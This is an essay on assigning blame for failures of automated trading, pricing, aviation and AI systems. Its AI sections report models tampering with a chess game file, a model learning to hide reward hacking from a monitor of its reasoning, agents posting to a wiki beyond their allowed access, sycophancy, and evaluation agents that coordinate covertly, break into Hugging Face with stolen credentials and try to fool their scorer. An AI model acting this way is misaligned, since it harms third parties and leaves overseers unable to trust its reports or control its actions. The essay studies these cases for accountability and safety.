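Critics have questioned how much of this would happen outside a simulation. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel analyzed the Q-learning algorithm in a 2022 paper and saw no immediate reason for alarm. A program that needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn is of little use to a shop that changes its prices once a day. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that the result also depends on how the program learns. Prices end up high if it updates only its estimate for the price it charged, but much closer to the competitive level if it also works out what it would have earned at other prices.

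The objection about speed is now somewhat weaker. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices. These models come with a lot of business knowledge and need no such training. They quickly reached high prices, and small differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high. Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German gas stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose if both seemed to have adopted pricing software but not if only one had. The rise began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with programs needing time to learn. However, the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software.

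Asker and his colleagues' result matters most for blame. The two versions of their program have the same objective, and neither is instructed to collude, but a designer would get very different prices depending on which one they chose. The high prices were therefore learned behavior that someone could have prevented if they had known to compare the two versions.

### Reward hacking

An AI system "hacks" its reward when it gets a high score in a way that the people who set the score would reject. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an example in which the research group Palisade told OpenAI's model o3 to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for it. The model never won a normal game. In 88% of runs it tampered with the game, for instance by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried something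 similar in 36% of 123 runs.

Ward comments that "nothing malfunctioned". The instruction to win left out the requirement to play by the rules, so this was partly a specification failure. But most human players would take that requirement for granted. A model's training can explain why it does not, because training strengthens cheating that scores well and goes unnoticed.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) describes the incentive for an AI agent that receives a reward for completing its task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. As an invented example, suppose the agent gains 10 points for success and loses 20 if caught, and it succeeds 60% of the time if it obeys the rule and 90% if it breaks it.

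| Chance that the monitor catches a violation | Average score for obeying | Average score for breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 5 |
| 15% | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | 6 | 7 |

If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the agent scores higher by obeying the rule. But training can also teach it to be harder to catch, and once it has halved the risk, it scores higher by breaking the rule. Baum concludes that more training can make such a system less safe, and that better monitors reduce the problem but don't remove it. This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how often this happens in real training runs.

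Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers a chance to spot cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty by not writing about its shortcuts.

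Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The share of hacks the model did not disclose rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

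These percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's answers. If the signs of hacking in the solutions roughly track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. So the penalty seems to have done much more to hide hacking than to reduce it.

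In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the process that assigned the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the misplaced penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but it comes from one small run, which Google did not use for any model it released.

The accident was partly a defect and partly learned behavior. Applying the penalty to the reasoning was a defect because Google's engineers had not intended it, and someone could have found it by reading the training setup. The silence was learned, and reading the setup would only have suggested that it might happen.

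Researchers are less sure how much rewarding cheating in training worsens a model's other behavior. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models trained on tasks where cheating was possible learned to cheat consistently, across a range of models and settings. They also behaved very badly in some unrelated tests, but not in others. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by a second team, reports that two larger models trained on a wide variety of such tasks learned to cheat without becoming egregiously misaligned. A designer can therefore expect a model to exploit a poorly protected score, but cannot yet predict with much confidence what else it will learn from doing so.

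### Did the designers own the result?

On one view, attributing these failures to "dynamics" and "emergence" is a sophisticated way of blaming the computer, because people made the choices behind them. Someone chose LTCM's 25:1 leverage, someone made profit the only objective, and someone at Google set up the penalty. These choices were voluntary and usually profitable.

This is often right about who should pay, but it is too broad as a claim about who did something wrong, because it treats a designer who ignored a known danger the same as one who faced a new one. It helps to separate what designers could have foreseen, what they could have tested and what would only show up in use.

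| | What designers could foresee | What they could have tested | What appears only in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds with similar holdings | That others might sell at the same time, at least after 1987 and 1998 | Their own losses if 5, 10 or 20 identical funds followed the same rule | How many such funds exist, and who will buy from them |
| Traders who check rivals' bets | That rivals might share a blind spot | The cost of a failed merger that everyone expected to succeed | Which obstacle everyone has missed |
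| Learning programs that set prices | That prices might settle too high, since about 2020 | Their program's prices against copies of itself and against other designs | What rivals' programs have learned |
| AI trained on a score | That it will exploit gaps in the score | Whether it cheats when cheating is easy, with and without a penalty on its reasoning | Which gaps it finds in places nobody thought to test |

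The first column supports the objection more than the designers' defenders usually admit. By August 2007, quant managers had the examples of 1987 and LTCM, and Danielsson and Shin had explained five years earlier how to think about other people's reactions in a stress test. Khandani and Lo say one cause of the losses was a "general lack of awareness" of how crowded the strategy had become. Managers could not have known how many imitators they had, but they could have asked what would happen if there were many. The excuse also weakens with time, because a company that lets learning programs set its prices today can hardly say that high prices were unimaginable.

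Testing helps less with interaction than with learning. Google could compare two training runs because it controlled both, whereas a trading firm controls only its own program. MacKenzie (2019), in *How Algorithms Interact*, explains that trading programs affect one another mostly through the exchange's order book, the electronic list of offers to buy and sell, and that the data they receive from it are anonymous. A firm can replay last year's orders to its new program, but the recorded orders will not react to it, and a spiral depends on those reactions. Even after 185 interviews, MacKenzie found the interaction of algorithms difficult to study. Those who can see several firms at once, such as lenders, exchanges and regulators, are best placed to measure crowding, though suppliers of risk software can at least count their customers.

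For AI, a second limit is that an agent able to tell safety training from ordinary work can learn to follow the rules only in safety training, as Baum points out. A good test result may then show only how the model behaves in tests. Agents in live use can also find openings that the designers never listed. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that in June 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to read the internet but not write on it, found a way to use their reading access to post on a German wiki, where they shared answers.

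What a laboratory can be expected to foresee is changing quickly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make an unwanted trait more common. Its researchers write that qualitative arguments currently dominate the subject. While that is the case, it would be harsh to blame a laboratory for failing to predict a particular trait. It is fairer to ask whether its staff looked for unwanted traits during training, and what limits they set on the system in case they had missed one.

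## Does blaming designers help or hinder learning?

Blaming a designer can do harm, even when the designer fully deserves it, if it leads other people to hide their mistakes. It can also do good if it makes other firms pay for precautions they have been putting off. Lawyers and economists tend to stress the benefit, while safety researchers tend to stress the harm.

### Making the firm pay

The economic case for blame is that whoever controls a precaution should have a reason to pay for it. Suppose a trading firm's program could malfunction and cost other investors $100 million. The firm can do nothing, or it can check every outgoing order for $0.5 million a year. It can also add a second system that recalculates each order independently, which raises the yearly bill to $2 million. These invented figures are in millions of dollars a year:

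| Precautions | Cost to the firm | Chance of an accident | Average harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Order check | 0.5 | 1% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Order check and second system | 2.0 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The order check gives the lowest total. Under Learned Hand's test, the firm would be negligent to leave it out, because it costs $0.5 million and prevents $2 million of harm on average. Leaving out the second system would not be negligent, since it would cost another $1.5 million and prevent only another $0.5 million of harm. But if the firm never has to pay for harm to others, its cheapest option is to do nothing.

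Two kinds of liability would lead the firm to buy the order check. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so its costs are the totals in the last column. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it was careless. If courts expect an order check, a firm without one will pay $3 million a year on average, while a firm with one will pay only the $0.5 million for the check.

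Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky trading they allow. Suppose a trading program earns $1 million a year, costs a careful firm $0.5 million and does $1 million of harm to others, for a total cost of $1.5 million. Under the negligence rule, the firm doesn't pay for the harm, so it makes $0.5 million a year and keeps the program running. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm, so it would lose $0.5 million a year and switch the program off.

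This reasoning supports making firms liable, because they decide how much to spend on safety and no individual programmer could pay $100 million. Investors on the other side of a faulty program's trades can do very little to protect themselves.

Enforcement can also reveal facts. Knight's chief executive spoke of a "large bug", while the SEC gave the fullest public account of the reused flag and the missing counter. Sometimes the prospect of having to explain a failure is enough to change how a firm works. Min and Borch describe a 2013 German law that required trading firms to label their orders so that regulators could trace each decision to an algorithm. The sociologist Nathan Coombs found that this imperfect law gave compliance officers more authority and a closer connection to trading.

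In 2018, Tyler Capital, the London trading firm that Min and Borch studied, hired an American law firm to simulate a catastrophic trading failure and then question the staff as regulators would. Tyler had to loosen some of its controls to make the simulated failure possible. The lawyers judged its protections "extremely strong", but the firm still tightened some of its monitoring afterward.

The last argument for blame is that "the system did it" can be an excuse. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his normal accident theory that some accidents are unavoidable, but even he objected when other scholars applied the theory to the 2008 financial crisis. He said the crisis came from what people had done, including wrongdoing by financiers.

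### Where liability stops working

Firms can respond sensibly to liability only if they have some idea of what they might owe. *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (Yadav, 2016) compares a trading firm with a toymaker that expects 5% of its toys to be defective. The toymaker can estimate the likely harm, track the toys and set money aside. A trading firm writes its program before the market opens, guessing how other programs will behave, and an error can spread across several exchanges in seconds. The firm would have to guess both the chances and the $100 million in the table above.

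The firm may also be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose the firm in the example has only $20 million. Under strict liability, skipping the order check costs it 3% of $20 million, or $0.6 million a year. Installing the check costs $0.5 million plus 1% of $20 million, or $0.7 million, so the firm skips it. Under the negligence rule, the firm would still install the check unless it had less than about $17 million. Yadav adds that traders who could be ruined by even a minor mistake may decide to "go for broke".

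She is right about small firms, but Knight's failure suggests a different weakness in the deterrence argument. Knight bore most of the loss and nearly collapsed, so it already had a strong financial reason to install a capital limit that worked, but its executives believed their controls were adequate. Liability deters people from taking risks they know about, but does less to prevent those they have overlooked. A rule that requires a specific limit in advance can help with both, and it doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay afterward.

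Yadav finds the negligence standard hard to set as well. If regulators tolerate many errors, traders have less reason to prevent them. If they tolerate few, so many firms will be in breach that regulators can pursue only the worst, and the others may accept the risk of being pursued.

Blame is even harder to assign when several parties share it. A faulty Goldman Sachs program once bought around 800,000 option contracts in seventeen minutes, and other traders kept dealing with it at a profit until the exchanges agreed to unwind the trades. It is hard to say they should have stopped, because if every program stopped whenever something looked odd, there might be nobody left to trade with.

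Enforcement also doesn't always bring out the facts. Traders understand their own programs far better than regulators do, and Yadav thinks they can use that advantage to bargain for a lesser charge. The SEC settled its first fraud case against an algorithmic trading firm in October 2014, five years after the trades. That same month, the prices of American government bonds soared and fell back within minutes, and a joint official inquiry found several possible contributing factors but no single cause. Finding the cause of a crash that involved hundreds of firms is much harder than finding a missing counter in one firm's code.

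### Punishment and silence

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker contrasts punishing people with learning from what they did. Summarizing him in training slides from June 2026, Laursen writes, "You can learn or you can blame". In this account, people who punish treat the culprit as the unusual part of the failure, so they can keep their beliefs about everything else. The culprit learns not to get caught next time. People who want to learn assume that the system produces failures and try to remove the conditions behind them.

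Most safety organizations don't go that far. They aim for a "just culture", in which employees can report honest mistakes without punishment but remain accountable if they knowingly break safety rules. A 2004 guide by GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, reproduces the psychologist James Reason's questions for telling the two apart. Did the person intend the act and its result? Had they taken drugs or alcohol? Did they knowingly break a procedure, and if so, was it workable? Would someone else with the same training have done the same thing?

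The last question is the "substitution test". According to the guide, blame has no useful role if experienced colleagues say they would probably have acted the same way. The test is a good defense against hindsight if the colleagues try to judge from what the person could see at the time.

Organizations differ on which conduct they punish. New Zealand's aviation regulator tries to reserve enforcement for recklessness and not extend it to ordinary negligence. Alaska Airlines promised not to discipline staff for most errors they reported, except for a "series of errors" that showed a general lack of care. It defined a series as "anything over one", which could discourage an employee from reporting a second mistake.

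Technology companies have a similar practice. After an outage, site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, write a "blameless postmortem". They record what happened and what each person knew at the time, assume that everyone acted reasonably on that information, and agree on repairs. But reviewers who are not allowed to criticize anyone might also hesitate to say that an executive refused to pay for testing.

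A just culture for employees is compatible with liability for their employer. The firm can pay for carelessness, as the economic argument requires, while a technician remains able to say, "I missed a server," as the safety argument requires. The two conflict if the firm discourages its staff from writing things down because anything they write could become evidence against it.

### What happened when Denmark removed the penalty

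The most detailed figures on punishment and reporting come from Danish aviation. In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) puts the number of reports in 1998 at half the 1996 number.

Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001 so that pilots, controllers and mechanics who report an incident within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined, unless they were grossly negligent or had abused drugs or alcohol (SKYbrary, *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, 2024). The law also makes it an offense to reveal a reporter's identity or to fail to report an incident.

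In the first year of Denmark's non-punitive reporting system, air traffic controllers filed 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before. This famous comparison is misleading because the 15 earlier reports apparently all concerned "losses of separation", in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Reports of that kind rose about threefold, to between 40 and 50. Most of the other reports covered lesser problems that controllers had not previously reported. Reports from pilots rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

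Even these smaller increases can't be credited to immunity alone, because the same law also made reporting compulsory and confidential. The air traffic service also set up a new department with six investigators, briefed its controllers at length and let them report by computer. The drop after 1997 is better evidence in one way, because publicity changed while the penalties apparently did not. But accident investigators also stopped passing extra information to the regulator then, which may have contributed to the drop.

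A Dutch case suggests that prosecution can discourage reporting. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to brake when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, whom the court found partly to blame but did not punish. Moxon reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, linked the case to a 50% fall in reporting. The controllers' international federation, IFATCA, also argues that prosecution creates a "don't get caught" culture, though its members have an interest in avoiding prosecution.

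More reports are useful only if they lead to fewer accidents. Christensen gives one encouraging example from Denmark, where the regulator began a campaign in autumn 2002 against runway incursions (aircraft or vehicles on a runway without permission). Private aviation had 23 reported incursions in 2002, then 52, 31, 18 and 9 over the next four years. The rise to 52 may mean only that more pilots were reporting. The later fall is more likely to be real, since the regulator was still receiving an average of about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year. However, most of the trouble was at a single airport, and there is no comparison with a country that had no campaign.

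Safety can also improve without better reporting. FlightGlobal reported that an independent study had found that, after two fatal collisions in 2001 and 2002, European air traffic management became safer in every respect except reporting and data sharing. Fear of punishment is only one reason people don't report problems. Hudson, in *Drawing the Line*, adds that they may worry about looking unprofessional or giving their superiors unwelcome news.

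Hospital research points the same way. In 1996 Amy Edmondson compared eight nursing teams in two hospitals and found that the better-led teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to report mistakes, not more likely to make them. She compared only a few existing teams, so her study can't show what would happen if a hospital stopped punishing its staff.

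People probably report less when they fear exposure or punishment, but it is much less certain how large the effect is or how many accidents the extra reports prevent. The evidence also all concerns pilots, controllers and nurses. Programmers may well react the same way, and AXA Rosenberg's concealment of a coding error fits the pattern. But designers often work in large teams and may not learn of a failure until long after they caused it.

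Denmark's immunity protects a controller who reports that two planes came too close, but the ordinary law applies after an accident such as a collision. Regulators could adopt the same division for trading or AI, protecting people who report small failures while still holding firms liable for disasters.

### When every firm is careful

Reporting works best when someone can recognize a danger and remove it. Perrow developed normal accident theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to explain accidents that happen when nobody can do this. He thought such accidents were inevitable in systems with two features. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. The other is tight coupling, where one part's output feeds straight into the next and leaves no time to intervene.

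Extra safety devices may not help, since they add complexity and can make people overconfident. Perrow proposed abandoning any technology whose risks outweighed its benefits, and he favored closing all American nuclear plants.

Researchers who study "high-reliability organizations" are more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighters, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Staff look for small failures and report them, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations and prepare to recover from surprises. In an emergency they defer to whoever knows most, whatever that person's rank. One objection is that most of these organizations are public bodies without competitors, while a trading firm has to make money as well as be reliable.

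Min and Borch tested both theories against automated trading. They and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews with people at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, and they visited Tyler Capital three times. They found that Tyler had many of the habits of a high-reliability organization. After a ship's anchor cut Tyler's data cables, for example, the staff examined the cause together and reviewed how well they had responded.

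Such care can still make the market as a whole less stable. Min and Borch's main example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Fast traders buy price data directly from the exchanges and check it against a slower public feed. That day, the New York Stock Exchange's direct data was only about 0.008 seconds late on average, but its public data for several shares was more than 20 seconds late. Many firms' programs detected the mismatch and stopped trading, although the direct data they traded on was almost up to date. Together, these firms removed buyers from a falling market.

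Stop-loss orders can have a similar effect. Suppose a share falls from $100 to $97, where one firm has told its program to sell. That sale pushes the price down to $95 and triggers a second firm's order, which pushes it to $93 and triggers a third. Firms can't see each other's stop-losses in advance, because the orders stay hidden until the price reaches them.

The 189 interviews and the visits reveal a lot about how firms protect themselves, but the claim that their precautions together cause harm depends mainly on one crash. The official staff report said that the data pauses did not play "a dominant role" in that crash, while other researchers have argued that data delays were a critical part of it. Tyler is also unusual in having let Min and Borch use its name, partly, they suspected, because it hoped to set a standard for the industry.

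Still, the mechanism is plausible, and blame could make it worse. A designer who expects criticism for losing money in a crash, but none for leaving the market, will program an early exit. Exchanges do little to discourage this. Min and Borch note that the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement requires derivatives market makers (firms that agree to keep offering to buy and sell) to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam has the same requirement but waives it in "exceptional circumstances" such as extreme volatility, which is when other traders most need market makers. Min and Borch suggest a stronger duty to stay, balanced against a firm's need to shut down a malfunctioning program.

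### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

An accident in London on May 2, 2022, a public holiday, shows how well the lessons of Knight had lasted. A trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. At roughly $7,700 a unit, this created a $444 billion order. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority traces what happened to the order.

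| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Order as entered, in 349 companies' shares | $444 billion |
| Left after blocks in the order-entry system | $196 billion |
| Sent for sale after further blocks | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during the selling | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader canceled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The order-entry system had shown the trader 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed the warnings that traders could override. A second window then displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

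The substitution test gives a mixed result here. Many traders would probably dismiss 711 warnings without reading them all, especially if they were used to seeing harmless ones. Fewer might miss a total more than 3,000 times too large. The regulators accepted that the typing error was the immediate cause, but they fined only the firm and mostly criticized design choices. Citigroup's London desk had no absolute limit on the total value of a basket of shares. Its limit for each company's shares was $2 billion, which it later cut to $250 million.

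Human monitoring failed too. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, reports that one team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. Another team, covering for absent colleagues, did not react to 284 separate alerts. The first team did not send an e-mail about the problem until 20 minutes after the trader had discovered it and canceled the order.

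In some ways this was a great improvement on Knight. Citigroup's controls, together with the trader's cancellation after 14 minutes, kept 99.7% of the mistaken order from reaching a buyer. But the most important missing control was again an automatic limit on the total. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had installed one in May 2013, nine months after Knight's accident, though it is unclear whether it did so in response. The London desk went without one for another nine years.

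The regulators' wording had spread more successfully. In 2013 the SEC warned that fast trading could turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", and in 2024 the FCA wrote that it could "turn otherwise manageable errors into significant events".

London had an earlier warning in May 2018, when a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. An exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff split up the purchase and resubmitted orders for 2 million shares in time for the closing auction, but did not notice that the sale had been rejected until the auction had closed. The unbalanced purchase moved the price and cost the firm $2.7 million. Citigroup then programmed its system to keep orders within each exchange's size limits and placed restrictions on orders with no price limit.

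Those repairs were reasonable for that accident, but they would not have stopped a $444 billion basket. Knight had reacted in the same narrow way to its $7.5 million loss in 2011. The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its trading systems one at a time, without following an order all the way through them. The PRA had repeatedly told Citigroup that its controls were poor, as had the firm's own risk and compliance staff.

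The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, after discounts for settling. Together the fines exceeded the $48 million trading loss, whereas Knight's fine was a tiny fraction of its loss. According to 11KBW (2024), whose barrister advised the PRA, this was the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Citigroup expected to finish the remaining repairs by the end of 2025, more than three years after the accident. One case can't show how the rest of the industry learned, since firms whose limits stopped a similar mistake would not appear in an enforcement notice.

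### Which repairs follow from blame

Blaming designers helps learning most when the failure comes from a defect. At Knight it led to sensible repairs, such as removing dead code (Power Peg), testing what remained and connecting a capital limit to the router. The limit is the most valuable of these because it would have worked even if nobody had ever learned about Power Peg.

Blaming designers for a specification failure tends to produce a repair that is correct but too narrow. Citigroup's software enforced the limits it had, but nobody had specified a limit for the whole basket. Designers can easily add whatever control the last accident showed was missing, as Citigroup did in 2018, and leave the next gap open. They would do better to ask which other quantities have no limit, and to test the whole chain of systems with deliberately absurd orders.

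When a failure comes from several systems interacting, blaming a single designer can hide the cause. If Waddell & Reed had promised after the flash crash never again to tie its sales to trading volume, other firms' stop-losses and automatic pauses would have remained. If every designer had responded by making programs quicker to leave the market, the next crash might have been worse. Exchanges and regulators can still be held responsible because they designed the market's rules, but the useful criticism concerns those rules.

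According to Markets Media, Yadav proposes that trading venues pay into a common fund to compensate losses. The fund would draw first on the contribution of the venue at fault and then on everyone's, giving each venue a financial reason to improve and to watch the others. That incentive would reach the people who can see many firms at once, but the fund's managers would still have to decide which venue was at fault.

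When a system cheats, its developer is likely to train it not to cheat that way again. This can help, but training can also teach a model to disclose less. In the Gemini training run where Google accidentally penalized written reasoning, the model kept cheating but learned to mention it less. This only partly resembles the Danish pilots who stopped reporting, because training can have this effect without the model fearing anything. In both cases, penalizing disclosure leaves investigators with less to learn from.

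Many of these difficulties arise because designers cannot foresee everything their systems will do. One answer is to hold them responsible for monitoring a system and being able to stop it. In Tyler's cable accident, staff still had a slower way of watching the program, but the head of trading decided that this was not good enough and shut the program down. He did not need to predict a failure to make that decision.

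Such a duty is also fairer to judge afterward, because investigators can ask whether a firm had set a limit, whether anyone was watching and whether that person had the authority to act, rather than whether somebody should have guessed what would happen. Citigroup had no limit on the basket and its monitors missed the alerts, and both would have been failings even if nobody had made a typing error.

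The duty to stop a system has limits. Stopping has to be automatic where harm builds up in seconds, and it does not help when nobody notices the problem, as with the scaling error that went undetected at AXA Rosenberg for two years. A firm should shut down its own faulty program at once, but if hundreds of firms withdraw from a market together, they can deepen a crash. An exchange can avoid some of that damage by halting trading for everyone, so that no firm gains by leaving first.

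## Who has been blamed for recent AI incidents?

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each had to explain why its chatbot had suddenly started behaving badly. OpenAI blamed its own training and testing, while xAI blamed a change someone had made without permission.

### Flattery and an unauthorized change

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it on April 28. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin", but he compared OpenAI's second post to a good postmortem of an outage.

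The second explanation was OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In training, several reward signals rate the model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This signal and some other changes had each looked like an improvement, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

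Nobody at OpenAI asked for a model that flattered users, so this was learned behavior, just as the navigation app learns from star ratings to overstate journey times. It was also partly a specification failure, because someone chose to reward popularity. OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before launch, because some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". But the automatic tests looked good, the users who tried the update liked it, and none of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

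OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let bad behavior block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It also identified the decision that let the problem through, whereas Knight's chief executive had cited only "a large bug". Outsiders still had to trust OpenAI's account of the causes, because they could not see the reward signals or how each was weighted.

Less than three weeks later, xAI's chatbot Grok kept talking about "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 "an unauthorized modification was made" to Grok's prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives with each question. The change instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025)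 quotes xAI as saying that someone had got around its review process.

Grok apparently followed its instructions, so it is hard to call this a failure of the model. Whoever edited the prompt was one of Grok's designers for a few hours, but xAI's wording didn't mention that person.

xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that said Musk and President Trump were spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that an xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee that time. One such change might be mostly an individual's fault. A second within three months suggests that the firm had left the same door open, which is closer to the SEC's complaint about Knight's unchecked installation.

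After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on employees who edit them and have a team monitor its answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts is a good fix for this kind of failure, because anyone can then spot a strange instruction. It would not have helped with GPT-4o, whose flattery came from training.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious case so far began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep off the internet and apart from one another. It had turned off some of the safeguards found in the models its customers use, to see what these models could do.

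Some agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software library. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also reached the internet, where one found login details belonging to users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems without any person telling them to.

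Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. It said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on July 19. It linked that activity to the break-in the next day and announced its part on July 21.

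In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in a "security incident during model evaluation". It also said its AI had used stolen credentials and discovered an unknown vulnerability, according to Rebecca Boone's (2026) Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. On August 26, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators published much longer accounts. California's attorney general gave a third account when he sued OpenAI on November 16.

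| Account | Whom or what it names | Kind of failure it implies | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investigators | The agents, their impossible tasks and the message board | Learned behavior, and interaction among agents | None, because repairs were outside the agreed scope |
| OpenAI in August | The models, and OpenAI's own training, safeguards and response to warnings | Learned behavior that nobody was monitoring | Stricter isolation, compulsory monitoring and new training |
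| California | The company | Inadequate safeguards and misleading promises | Court orders and penalties, if the state wins |

### What the agents were trying to do

The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes their work (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

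Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. The agents soon worked out the secret codes by another route, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code obtained that way. So they put much of their effort into trying to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

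The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. According to the model, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main goal was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

OpenAI and Hugging Face described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. The investigators' account is more convincing because it draws on what many agents wrote, though the investigators did not check the classifications closely and the two motives overlapped. The difference matters because a company worried about theft would hide the answers better, which would not stop an agent that already has the answer and wants to disguise how it got it.

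The agents were also mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the code, so the break-in could not have raised any agent's score. It is therefore more accurate to say that the agents broke in because they expected it to help than because it scored well. We know of that expectation only from their written reasoning.

That reasoning also shows that many agents recognized the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, though a few refused. When one agent proposed e-mailing a real person to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it. But in all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and no agent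 alerted one.

The agents also influenced one another. Some ruined their own chances of completing a task to run an experiment for the group. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A test of one agent working alone would have missed much of this.

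In the break-in, the agents made each other's behavior worse, as programs had in the flash crash. The important difference is that OpenAI had trained and launched all the agents, and could have watched every one and stopped them all. No single firm could see or answer for all the programs in the flash crash.

The investigation has serious limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential information. The investigators agreed not to examine how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its repairs would work. OpenAI also asked them to add one of their seven questions, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to get through so much material, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

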